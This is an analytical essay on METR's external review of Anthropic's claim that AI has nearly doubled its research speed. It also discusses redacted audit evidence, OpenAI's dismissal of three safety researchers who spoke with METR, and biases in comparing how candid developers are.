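The other section concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this. The company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

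Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

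METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it may have been narrowly truthful. But the private wording implies a somewhat less than even chance that the true figure exceeded two, and few readers of "not yet" would have guessed a chance nearly that high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also considered it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

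METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR got more access than it expected, Brinsa reports, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

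Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
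| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later speed-up look too large. It could also mean Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they can write an experiment in an afternoon, they may still wait weeks for the training run.

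The published figures alone would therefore not have settled whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. METR's conclusion also drew on redacted evidence, including most of what it had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for believing that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration, a share METR put at perhaps 80%. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. Outside experts, who could not see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

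METR was able to publish some inside information, the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could still have believed in a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores made that much harder to believe.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

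That same week, Anthropic said in the filing it needed to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company had moved from "not yet" to "met" in about three months. Outsiders can't tell how much of that change came from faster progress, new forecasts or METR's scrutiny.

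### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which Brookings published in September 2026 after leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators in, asks how to ensure that the evaluators' results are useful. In the November study, for example, METR had more access than in any of its earlier reviews of Anthropic, but METR said readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

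Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing concrete evidence. With that evidence published, readers would still have to trust an auditor's honesty, but not its judgement on hard scientific questions.

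She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they struggle to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain than company employees do from going faster. The public could judge the auditors, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods in an appendix but left out the investigators' prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could, which was not true of the November study.

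Anthropic's case for confidentiality is stronger here than for an ordinary trade secret. If the redacted material explains how to make AI research faster, its release could speed up every developer, including those that take fewer precautions. Cotra favours slowing AI development, and someone who shares that view could support both her argument for transparency and some of Anthropic's redactions.

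The loss to readers depends partly on which way the verdict goes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all auditors are lenient and approve every model, while the other half are honest and approve 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a model is safe should be only 61% confident after an approval, because a lenient auditor would have approved it anyway. After a rejection, the reader should be 89% confident that the model is unsafe. METR's November verdict was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own public statement, so leniency is a poor explanation for it. But an auditor whose staff worry a great deal about AI could be biased toward harsh verdicts, and readers would need to see the evidence to tell whether METR was.

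Readers also can't narrow the range of values that a bare verdict allows, and other people base their own estimates on it. Cotra reasons that if software alone has doubled the overall pace of progress, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, because computing still contributes its share at the old rate. Research also needs computing for experiments, so in a simple economic model researchers must be working faster by the square of that factor, or about 6 to 9 times as fast. She allows for more uncertainty, then settles on roughly 10 times because new ideas get harder to find.

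On the same assumptions, before that last adjustment, researchers would have to be about 2 to 2.6 times as fast for an overall speed-up of 1.3, and 16 to 25 times as fast for an overall speed-up of 3. METR said that neither overall speed-up would have surprised it, and the evidence that might help an outsider choose between them is largely redacted.

A developer could let more people read the full evidence without publishing it. A second auditor could review it and say whether it agreed with METR's conclusion, which would test METR's judgement without helping a rival. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the complete version. Legislators would then decide who saw it, and if the company expected another subpoena, it would have less reason to invite an auditor again.

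### Information that comes from employees

Employees can correct a misleading public statement that their company does not want to correct. Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can talk to an auditor.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, but did not describe them. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

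The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

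The public record doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI has published neither what the researchers shared nor what the policy said. A company that can't enforce its rules about secrets will let in fewer auditors. But a company could also apply those rules more strictly to employees whose disclosures embarrass it.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may become more cautious. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If 20 employees know of a serious problem and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an auditor, the auditor has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If caution cuts each employee's chance to 2%, the auditor's chance falls to 33%. A developer could limit this effect by stating in writing beforehand what its staff may tell an auditor. That would protect employees who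 follow the rules and make it easier for outsiders to assess a dismissal for breaking them.

### Why the most open developer may look worst

All the reviews described here involve the same developer and the same auditor. They can't show how often AI developers in general make misleading public statements about safety, or whether another auditor would have found the same faults. Several reviews cover related claims about successive Claude models, so they aren't independent tests of Anthropic's candour.

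Anthropic also chose to give METR the material. A developer that expected an auditor to contradict its public claims would have more reason to refuse, so its claims would be missing from comparisons like this one. METR's general agreement with Anthropic about risk is therefore a poor guide to what METR would find at companies that grant less access.

Counting faults can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose one company has made 5 misleading statements and lets an auditor check 80% of its claims, while another has made 20 and allows checks on 10%. On average the auditor will find 4 at the first company and 2 at the second, so the more honest company will look twice as bad. The public knows about Anthropic's doubtful checklist answer, the miscounted survey response and the cautious private wording because Anthropic let METR look. No comparable record exists for most of Anthropic's competitors.

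A developer can invite the same unfair comparison by what it publishes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contains a good deal of alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He was moderately reassured, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst of it. If readers reacted only to the alarming passages, other developers would have a reason to publish less.

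Auditors can make comparisons fairer by reporting how many claims they checked as well as how many faults they found. METR came close to this in its 2025 review, where it graded 16 of Anthropic's claims individually. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other 2.
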